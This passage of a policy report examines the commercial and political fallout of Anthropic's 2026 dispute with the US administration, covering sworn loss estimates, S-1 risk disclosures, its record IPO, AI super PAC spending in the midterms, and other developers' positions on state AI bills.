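By 4 March the run rate had reached about $19 billion, according to one of Reuters' sources. The increase of $5 billion in a few weeks was 25 times the agreement's full value, so the lost contract alone was too small to have frightened investors. Most of that growth must have come before the ban, which was only five days old, so it doesn't show that the dispute helped sales.

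Investors mainly feared that Hegseth's announcement about military contractors would drive away customers outside the government. The company disputed his authority from the start, but customers' lawyers might still advise caution, whatever the law allowed.

### The losses Anthropic's executives swore to

Three Anthropic executives said in sworn declarations filed with the lawsuit in March that the Pentagon's blacklisting could affect billions in sales and harm the company's reputation, according to *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report reprinted by The Standard.

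Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, estimated that the loss would depend on how customers interpreted the government's actions. If they thought they only had to stop using Claude in work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their federal contracts, the loss would be much larger, and revenue from defense contractors and similar companies could fall by 50 to 100 percent. Based on how likely each kind of customer was to choose the more cautious reading, he estimated that the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars".

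The head of public sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, predicted an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He had expected the public sector to bring in more than half a billion dollars in 2026, and said that revenue could disappear if defense contractors cut ties. The table compares these sums with the February run rate.

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
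|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, maximum per year | $100 million | 0.7 percent |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts (Ramasamy) | over $150 million | over 1.1 percent |
| All expected public sector revenue (Ramasamy) | over $500 million | over 3.6 percent |
| Company-wide loss, if "multiple billions" means only two (Rao) | $2 billion | 14 percent |

The items in the table overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Most of the possible loss came from Hegseth's announcement about contractors.

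Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave specific examples:

- A partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended expected business worth more than $100 million.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million together.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, and cited the "situation" with the Pentagon.

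More than 100 business customers had also contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about being associated with it.

These examples total about $300 million, but most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win, or deals that had stalled and might resume. The definite losses were the partner's existing contract, worth several million dollars a year, and the $5 million cut. The partner's government project was for a civilian health agency with no part in the military dispute. Rao's estimate for defense contractors was a forecast, not a count of contractors that had already stopped using Claude.

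Officials also added to customers' worries directly. In passages of his declaration quoted by The Times of India, Rao wrote that the Pentagon had contacted several companies part-owned by one of Anthropic's major investors to ask about their use of Claude. The companies became uncertain whether they could keep using it. Such a query is an easy way to put pressure on a company, since officials don't have to order anyone to do anything.

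Rao also feared a downward spiral in which Anthropic would lose customers, investors would then lose confidence, and the company would be unable to pay for the computing power it needed to compete. He said Anthropic had taken in just over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling products, but had needed more than $60 billion of outside capital. That makes it much more dependent on investors' confidence than a company that can pay for its own growth.

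The executives swore to these figures, and false statements could have brought serious legal trouble. But they had a strong reason to emphasize the worst case, because Anthropic was asking for an emergency order, which a court grants only if the plaintiff faces harm that later compensation could not repair. Their estimates also assumed that the government's measures would remain in place, but Judge Lin suspended most of them on 26 March.

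### Public support and later revenue

Many consumers responded to the ban by trying Claude. By Monday, 2 March, it was the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and Mathews reported that it also led the Android store. Anthropic said more people signed up that day than on any previous day. Supporters wrote thank-you messages in chalk outside its San Francisco offices.

These new users were reacting to Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and to the government's punishment of the company, so their support is not evidence of what a company gains from endorsing an AI law. Nobody reported a similar surge after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a law that few consumers had heard of. The surge also had limited financial value, because free downloads bring in no revenue until users subscribe, and Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses.

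Business sales continued to grow. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. At its early March rate, it would have taken in about $9.5 billion over those six months. Revenue must therefore have grown quickly after the ban, even though the company had to withdraw its two newest models in June.

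So the spiral Rao feared did not happen. Anthropic could still have missed out on several billion dollars in revenue while growing this fast. Lin's injunction also makes it impossible to say how customers would have behaved if the broad ban had lasted.

Anthropic's government business did suffer. Contracts with government agencies accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Reuters in Mint. Ramasamy's forecast of half a billion dollars would have been about 3.6 percent of the February run rate. Public sector sales may include sales through contractors, and rapid growth elsewhere would have shrunk the government's share anyway. But the comparison suggests that Anthropic lost, or failed to win, a good deal of government work, which it could afford because its other sales had grown so much.

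### What the S-1 warned investors about

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It published the document on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

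Stanciuc reports that Anthropic told investors its engagement with policymakers and its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company added that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Anthropic didn't name Trump in this passage.

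The company also said that hostile officials could investigate it, enforce rules against it that they didn't enforce against similar rivals, treat it worse in government procurement and refuse it licences. Rahman quotes a warning about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists temporarily. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that this is not a count of current staff, and that the filing doesn't show that officials had taken any action against them.

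The administration was making it harder for companies across the technology industry to hire foreign staff. It had suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several others from a programme that employers use to sponsor workers for green cards. So if Anthropic's staff had trouble with their visas, it would be difficult to tell whether the administration was punishing the company or applying its general policy.

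Lawyers write risk-factor sections defensively. If a company leaves a serious danger out of its registration statement and the shares fall, investors can sue under American law without proving that it meant to mislead them. Listing a danger that never materializes carries no comparable penalty, so remote risks appear alongside likely ones, usually with no indication of how probable each is. Anthropic's filing also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The passage on political backlash therefore shows that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning, but not that they expected it to happen.

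Anthropic's statements about what has already happened are better evidence than its warnings about what might, because a company could also mislead investors by describing something that had already occurred as only a possibility. Anthropic wrote that its positions "have attracted" criticism, and it listed past events such as the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions. It said it "may experience material revenue losses" from the ban and the designation, but gave no figure for losses so far. The warning mentions regulation and safety together, so it doesn't show whether support for a particular law caused any of this.

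According to Reuters, companies with government customers often warn that a change of policy could hurt them. SpaceX had told investors in its own prospectus that worse relations with federal agencies could lose it business. Anthropic gave a broader warning that the government's view of the company could affect commercial customers and partners, and that reputational damage could last whatever the outcome of the disputes. Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The executives described the same effects in March, when the company was arguing for an injunction. The claim is more credible when made to investors, even allowing for defensive drafting, because the company would rather have presented itself to them as a safe investment.

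Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's summary that the company "has no plans of changing its behavior". The warning also helps protect Anthropic, because investors who bought shares after reading it will find it hard to complain later that they did not know the company's politics might cost them money.

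Other political risks had little to do with Anthropic's support for regulation. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that the prospectus would describe public fear and anger about AI. Shortly before the midterm elections, Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* argued that bipartisan opposition to data centres could leave the company with opponents in Congress as well as the White House. Voters who object to data centres' use of water and electricity are unlikely to be swayed by the owner's position on SB 53.

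### The price of the shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale of about 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. The founders sold more than 23 million of these shares, so nearly $2 billion went to them and the rest to the company, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), an NPR report. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised a further $26 billion.

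The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. That valued Anthropic at about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that employees and others have the right to receive later. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available.

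Investors had nevertheless expected an even higher valuation earlier in the autumn. According to The Paypers (2026), potential buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on 5 November, they discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion.

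The reported cause of the first cut was financial. Anthropic published its political warnings in the same month, so they may have had some influence, but they described disputes that investors had been reading about since February. The second cut came from a fall in the whole market, which may also have had a political cause. It came two days after the midterm elections, and NPR reported that technology shares sank after the vote because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry.

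If so, investors were worried about regulation itself, not about the government punishing a company that supported it. Anthropic was asking for stricter rules while potential shareholders were valuing AI companies lower because they expected such rules. An investor could reasonably see that advocacy as a cost, even if no official retaliated. But the fall also hit companies that had lobbied against AI laws, and investors had other worries, including the cost of data centres and, by the time of the listing, the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

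At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, but only about $1.1 trillion counting just the shares that already existed. Whether the offer price beat the lower estimates depends on which count is used.

### The founders' votes

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the company's votes but, according to The Paypers, own only about 10 percent of its shares. On those figures, each share they hold must carry about nine times as many votes as an outsider's share.

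In most public companies, a dissatisfied investor can buy a large stake, persuade other shareholders to join in, and replace the directors. At Anthropic, this cannot succeed by majority vote while the founders vote together. If a shareholder proposed that the company stop supporting AI legislation and every outside investor agreed, the proposal would get 49.9 percent of the votes and fail.

Shareholders can still sell, and a falling price would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new ones. The company has committed nearly $900 billion to computing power and data centres, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. The $107 billion it raised in November, including the founders' portion, is about 12 percent of that. Growing revenue may cover much of the rest, but Anthropic will probably have to return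 to investors or lenders, who can ask for better terms if they think its politics make it riskier.

The founders would also lose money if the shares fell. *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, reports that each now has more than $20 billion. They have pledged to give 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price, but their chosen causes would still lose money if it fell.

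Amodei told the audience at the opening ceremony, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The voting structure makes it easier to resist business pressure, but it does little against political pressure, because a government can cancel contracts or restrict exports without owning a share. The structure also means that if the founders decided to drop their support for regulation, shareholders who had bought Anthropic's stock because of its principles could not outvote them.

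### What the listing cannot show

The successful listing makes it hard to argue that political disputes seriously damaged Anthropic's ability to raise money. At the offer price, the company's fully diluted value was nearly four times its February valuation of $380 billion. But the listing does not show what the company would have been worth without the disputes.

A share price combines investors' views of a company's growth, its costs and many other things, along with the mood of the market. If investors would have valued Anthropic 5 percent more highly had it never quarrelled with the administration, the difference on a valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about $75 billion, or 375 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Even so, nobody could have detected it from the first day's trading. The quarrel may instead have raised the valuation, because the publicity in March brought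 Anthropic new users, and some customers may trust a supplier more for refusing the Pentagon.

OpenAI had better relations with Trump than Anthropic did. It postponed its stock market listing to 2027 after the Hugging Face incident and was reportedly seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's higher valuation doesn't show that its disputes did it no harm, because the two valuations come from different kinds of sale and the companies also differ in growth, costs and recent safety problems.

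Economists usually measure how a political event affects a company by comparing the move in its share price when the news breaks with the move in the rest of the market. They couldn't do this for the February ban or the June restrictions because Anthropic's shares didn't start trading on an exchange until 19 November. If officials attack the company again, or it endorses another contested law, investors' reaction will be visible within minutes.

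## Election spending for and against AI regulation, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry began raising money to defeat politicians who had written AI laws they disliked. Anthropic and its employees later funded a large part of a rival effort. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the two networks were among the biggest single-issue spenders in the country, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Elon Musk spent nearly four times as much as both networks combined.

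### How a super PAC works

American law limits how much a person may give to a candidate for Congress and bars companies from giving anything. A super PAC may accept unlimited sums from people and companies, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its advertising with their campaigns. It must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who its donors are and how much it spends for or against each candidate.

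Many super PACs work alongside a nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The nonprofit may lobby, run advertisements about issues and pass money to the super PAC, and it doesn't have to name its donors. When it passes money on, the FEC filing lists the nonprofit as the source, so outsiders can't tell who originally gave the money.

A super PAC can influence legislators whose races it never enters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI groups' strategy back to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Fairshake built up a large fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward allies in both parties. A legislator who watches a colleague lose after such a campaign may decide that supporting a regulation bill isn't worth the risk. Because a larger fund is a greater threat, these groups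 have a reason to announce the largest total they can.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the largest of the AI industry's super PAC networks. Its first FEC filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $50.3 million in receipts from 15 August to 31 December 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million on 22 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. OpenAI itself is not among the donors.

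Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave another $25 million between them in February 2026. By the end of March, the committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), including $75 million from the two men and the Brockmans.

The network announced much larger sums, at one point $140 million in commitments. Part of the gap may be pledges not yet paid, or money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't disclose its donors.

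The lead committee passes its money to other committees that buy the advertising. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Building the Future, which began advertising in October 2026, supports candidates who favour data centres. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the network's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic lobbied against a cruder version of that idea, the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

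According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, both networks accept some guardrails, including protections for children online, and disagree most about what should happen to state laws.

Andreessen Horowitz made its first payment of $25 million to the network 17 days before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the endorsement can't have caused the network's creation. By then, the investors had opposed state regulation for at least a year.

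### Meta's committees

Meta set up its own committees and concentrated on the states, where legislators were writing most of the AI laws it might have to obey. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial tracker, lists four:

- Forge the Future, for state races in Texas
- Making Our Tomorrow, in Illinois
- American Technology Excellence Project, with $45 million
- Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, with $20 million

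In late June the two committees with the most money were inactive, and Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in total. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta and Google were also backing another super PAC.

Committees that work only on state races generally report to state authorities, so FEC totals leave out much of Meta's money. Even a dormant $20 million fund in California could worry a state legislator considering a bill like SB 53.

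### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, launched the nonprofit Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The nonprofit is linked to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First passes money to the other two.

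Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources have flowed" to groups that opposed more regulation (WYSU, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July. *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by then the company was asking for more than SB 53 required and said that "transparency alone is insufficient" given how fast the most powerful models were advancing.

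Anthropic said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate, but this condition may have made little practical difference. Suppose a group plans to spend $30 million on public education and $50 million on elections. It can put a $20 million gift reserved for education toward the first budget and use other donors' money for the second. The condition would change the group's plans only if it had wanted to spend less than $20 million on education.

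Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). By the end of September, the group had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. It therefore could have funded the super PACs entirely with other donors' money and used Anthropic's for other work.

Anthropic's employees gave without any such condition. Amodei contributed $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists four more employees who gave about $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the super PAC sent $2 million on 12 June to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then spending heavily on a primary in Manhattan.

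### The Guardrails Alliance

Some supporters of regulation rejected both networks. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded in June 2026 with support from technology workers, campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of that month, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It later spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Republican running in Montana, who both lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group promised to oppose candidates backed by the AI industry. If it applies that promise consistently, it will have to oppose some of Public First's candidates too, because Anthropic and its staff are among Public First's main funders.

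Public First had already drawn that kind of criticism from the left. In North Carolina, its Democratic arm spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her March primary against Nida Allam, a progressive who promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) grouped Anthropic with OpenAI and Meta as companies that each try to convince the public they are the good ones while spending millions to influence elections. Foushee co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and wants federal standards for the technology, so Public First could reasonably see her as an ally. But Anthropic's critics could accurately say that money from its side helped defeat an opponent of the industry.

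### The primary of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to disclose safety incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The June Democratic primary became the most expensive House primary of the cycle, with more than $40 million in outside money, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

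According to FEC data to 1 December, Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores (Transformer's *Think Big* (2026)), and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million for him (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026)). Bores therefore had almost twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. Other groups spent at least another $17 million.

The networks' advertisements rarely discussed AI. Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, dobra aporte eleitoral para US$ 40 milhões* (2026) reports that, across the year's races, they filled local media with messages about public safety and the cost of living and did not mention the technology. Carson explained that voters recognise that AI is important but have other concerns when they vote. An advertisement about crime can defeat a legislator who wrote an AI law without persuading any voter that the law was bad, and other legislators will still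 notice who paid for it.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future therefore spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI safety rules, and another supporter won. Bores, however, had written such a law and knew the subject well.

It is harder to tell whether the money caused Bores's defeat. In March, when the networks had spent only $2.55 million, each showed Transformer a poll suggesting its own side was succeeding. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found it very unclear whether the spending was having any effect. A dollar spent on attacks may hurt a candidate more than a dollar of support helps, so the larger total on Bores's side doesn't prove that the attacks failed. He may also have lost for reasons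 unrelated to AI, since Lasher had his own supporters and the other outside groups had their own aims.

The race had clearer effects on Leading the Future. Public First Action's organisers attributed part of their fundraising to anger at the network's attacks on candidates who favoured regulation. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the network had named, distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

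### The November results

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won (85 percent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent), according to NDTV Profit. But Leading the Future often backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that in the Texas primaries it spent more than $1.2 million on two Republicans who avoided run-offs by winning more than half the vote. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. A group that supports the likely winner of a safe seat may gain a grateful member of Congress, but it has not shown that it can decide elections.

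Spending totals also vary by source. Public First claimed to have spent more than $63 million on the midterms, over twice the $26.4 million that its two spending committees reported spending for and against candidates. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, while Citation Needed found $37.3 million in FEC-reported spending for and against candidates. Issue advertisements, staff and transfers to other groups may explain the gaps. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

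The table shows six general election contests in which at least one network spent money. The Colorado figures come from Transformer, the Montana, Florida, Nebraska and South Carolina figures from Sataua, and the North Carolina figure from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

| Race | Spending by the AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
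| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $599,445 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) won |
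| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts beat an independent |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The Democrat won all five contests between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network backed them. In Florida, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the losing Republican. Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Public First lost with Singer the same night, probably for the same reason.

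Two authors of state AI laws won House seats. They were Wiener in California and Rutinel in Colorado, where he had championed regulation in the legislature. Bores, the third well-known sponsor of such a law to run for Congress, lost. These results could somewhat reassure a legislator weighing the risk of writing an AI bill, especially since Public First helped both winners.

### Data centres as another explanation

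Data centres were a more immediate complaint for voters than the rules for frontier models. Companies were building them across the country, and many people objected to having one nearby. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. In an NBC poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

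In South Carolina's Senate race, AI money became entangled with the dispute over data centers. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and Leading the Future's committees entered the race late, as the seat began to look unsafe. They spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most the industry spent on any competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. The spending may have reinforced Andrews's argument. But Democrats also won in Texas and Ohio in a national wave, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's spending.

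People can oppose data centres without supporting SB 53. Anthropic depends on data centres as much as its rivals do, and both networks promote AI in general. Still, the backlash changed politicians' calculations. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angering voters on AI than of the industry's spending.

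Leading the Future seems to have reached the same conclusion before the vote. It had $34 million across its network in late October but had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. It finished with just over $20 million left and says it will spend again in 2028.

### Whom the money punished

Leading the Future's attack spending targeted politicians, mostly Bores. According to Citation Needed, the network spent $8.2 million against candidates, which matches the amount it spent against Bores. The other 78 percent of its independent spending supported candidates it favored. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety.

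None of Leading the Future's spending on candidates was directed at Anthropic, so the company's loss was indirect. A company that endorses a bill needs a legislator to introduce it, and its endorsement is worth less if donors frighten legislators away. Anthropic also felt obliged to fund a defence. Its two donations totalled $40 million, about 0.25 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026. A smaller developer that supported regulation would find it hard to spend as much.

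The donors' interest in preventing state rules explains why they targeted Bores better than business rivalry does. Some observers did see rivalry behind the spending. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed's tracker, told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, and Brockman is its president. But a campaign against Bores would have been an unlikely way to hurt Anthropic's sales, and Meta, which did not share OpenAI's ownership, also wanted to prevent state rules.

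Candidates who benefited from this spending did not always agree with the groups behind it. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

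### Cost or protection for Anthropic

There is little evidence that Anthropic's first donation prompted Trump's ban on its products, although both came in the same month, which suggests a link. The Pentagon's memo justifying the designation gave four reasons, and the donation was not among them. The second donation, of the same size, brought no comparable response.

The Wall Street Journal suggested in July that the new donation could reignite the feud with the White House, whose views on AI were close to Leading the Future's. PYMNTS, which reported the Journal's suggestion, quotes no Republican official on the donation. Officials had been attacking Anthropic over regulation since 2025 without a donation to prompt them. Public First's support for Republicans may also have made it harder to describe the money as a gift to the Democrats.

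The donations made Sacks's charge of regulatory capture easier to repeat, because critics could now point to the $40 million Anthropic had spent promoting the rules it wanted. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Public First of serving Anthropic's business. Anthropic disclosed its gifts even though the nonprofit did not have to, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about self-interest.

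There is no sign that Public First's spending protected Anthropic from the administration. Its committees had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, some of it to support Republicans, but the Commerce Department still restricted Anthropic's newest models. Published accounts of why the department later lifted the restrictions do not credit any politician Public First had supported.

Congress is a more plausible source of protection. The new Democratic majority in the House includes Wiener, Rutinel and Foushee, who all want AI regulation and had Public First's help. However, not every Democrat will distinguish between AI companies. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", who now include Anthropic's founders.

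Public First's allies in Congress may be useful even if they pass no laws. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A federal law overriding state AI laws, which his network wants, would also need 60 votes. If Congress does nothing, Anthropic doesn't get the federal testing regime it has asked for, but SB 53 stays in force.

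## Whether other AI developers broke ranks

OpenAI spoke out more in favor of regulation after Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025 and after Trump's ban in February 2026, which suggests that Anthropic's treatment did not frighten it into silence. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and asked California for another way to comply with SB 53, but in 2026 it endorsed an Illinois law that trade associations were fighting, and then called for mandatory national rules. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not known to have endorsed any of the state laws that passed in those months, but they had also mostly kept quiet about SB 53 before Sacks's attack.

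Kirsten Martin, who heads the public policy college at Carnegie Mellon University, said in The Hill's article *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* that when a major company accepts regulation, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish". A second company that breaks ranks weakens the industry's united position more than the first. Sacks could present Anthropic as an ideological outlier, but that is harder to do with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

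### Six bills and five companies

The table shows each company's position on six state bills, in the order governors dealt with them, and marks the two main blows to Anthropic. A dash means the company has no known public position of its own.

| Bill | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Opposed by letter, 21 August 2024 | Opposed by letter | Opposed by letter | – | Musk in favour |
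| SB 53, California (signed 29 September 2025) | Asked on 11 August for another way to comply | – | No public opposition | – | – |
| **October 2025: Sacks attacks Anthropic** | | | | | |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | Says it supported the law | – | – | – | – |
| **February 2026: Trump bans Claude from federal agencies** | | | | | |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed 6 July 2026) | Endorsed in the spring | No reply to reporters | No reply to reporters | – | No reply to reporters |
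| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (signed 9 September 2026) | Endorsed on the day of signing | – | – | – | – |

In two of the cases covered here, an AI developer broke ranks with the industry over a binding rule. In August 2024, Musk wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. OpenAI later supported SB 315, an Illinois bill. NetChoice (2026) and CCIA (2026), two trade associations whose members have included Google and Meta, asked the governor to veto it, and a third, TechNet, objected to it in committee.

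A dash doesn't mean a developer was neutral. A large developer can let its trade association oppose a bill, and has little reason to oppose it by name unless it thinks doing so will change votes.

OpenAI supports the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law.

### OpenAI before the attack on Anthropic

OpenAI once asked for stricter regulation than any of these bills contained. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain capability level. Two years later, with Trump back in office, he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. Anthropic had lost nothing over regulation by then, so its example can't explain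 his change of position. The new administration's dislike of regulation may explain some of it, although OpenAI had already opposed state rules under Biden.

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, were matters of national security that federal agencies were better equipped to handle. It warned that states would compete with the federal government for a small number of experts and that companies might leave California. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since the letter objects to California enforcing safety protocols and setting up a board for frontier models but hardly discusses what a protocol should contain.

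The same letter named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They would have backed a federal AI safety institute, given researchers access to computing resources, and paid for AI education. As the letter describes them, none would have required a developer to do anything about the safety of its models.

A year later OpenAI tried a different approach to SB 53. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a similar code elsewhere. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) gave as examples the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the EU code and had already made a federal commitment, so the proposal could have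 exempted it from the start. In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) complained that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and that the patchwork could slow innovation without improving safety.

*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal an attempt to bypass the state's law in the name of harmonisation. The criticism fits the federal half of the proposal best. The European code is backed by law, and a company that follows it would be repeating much of the same work for California. An agreement with the American testing centre was voluntary, so California would have given up rules it could enforce in exchange for a company's promise to the centre.

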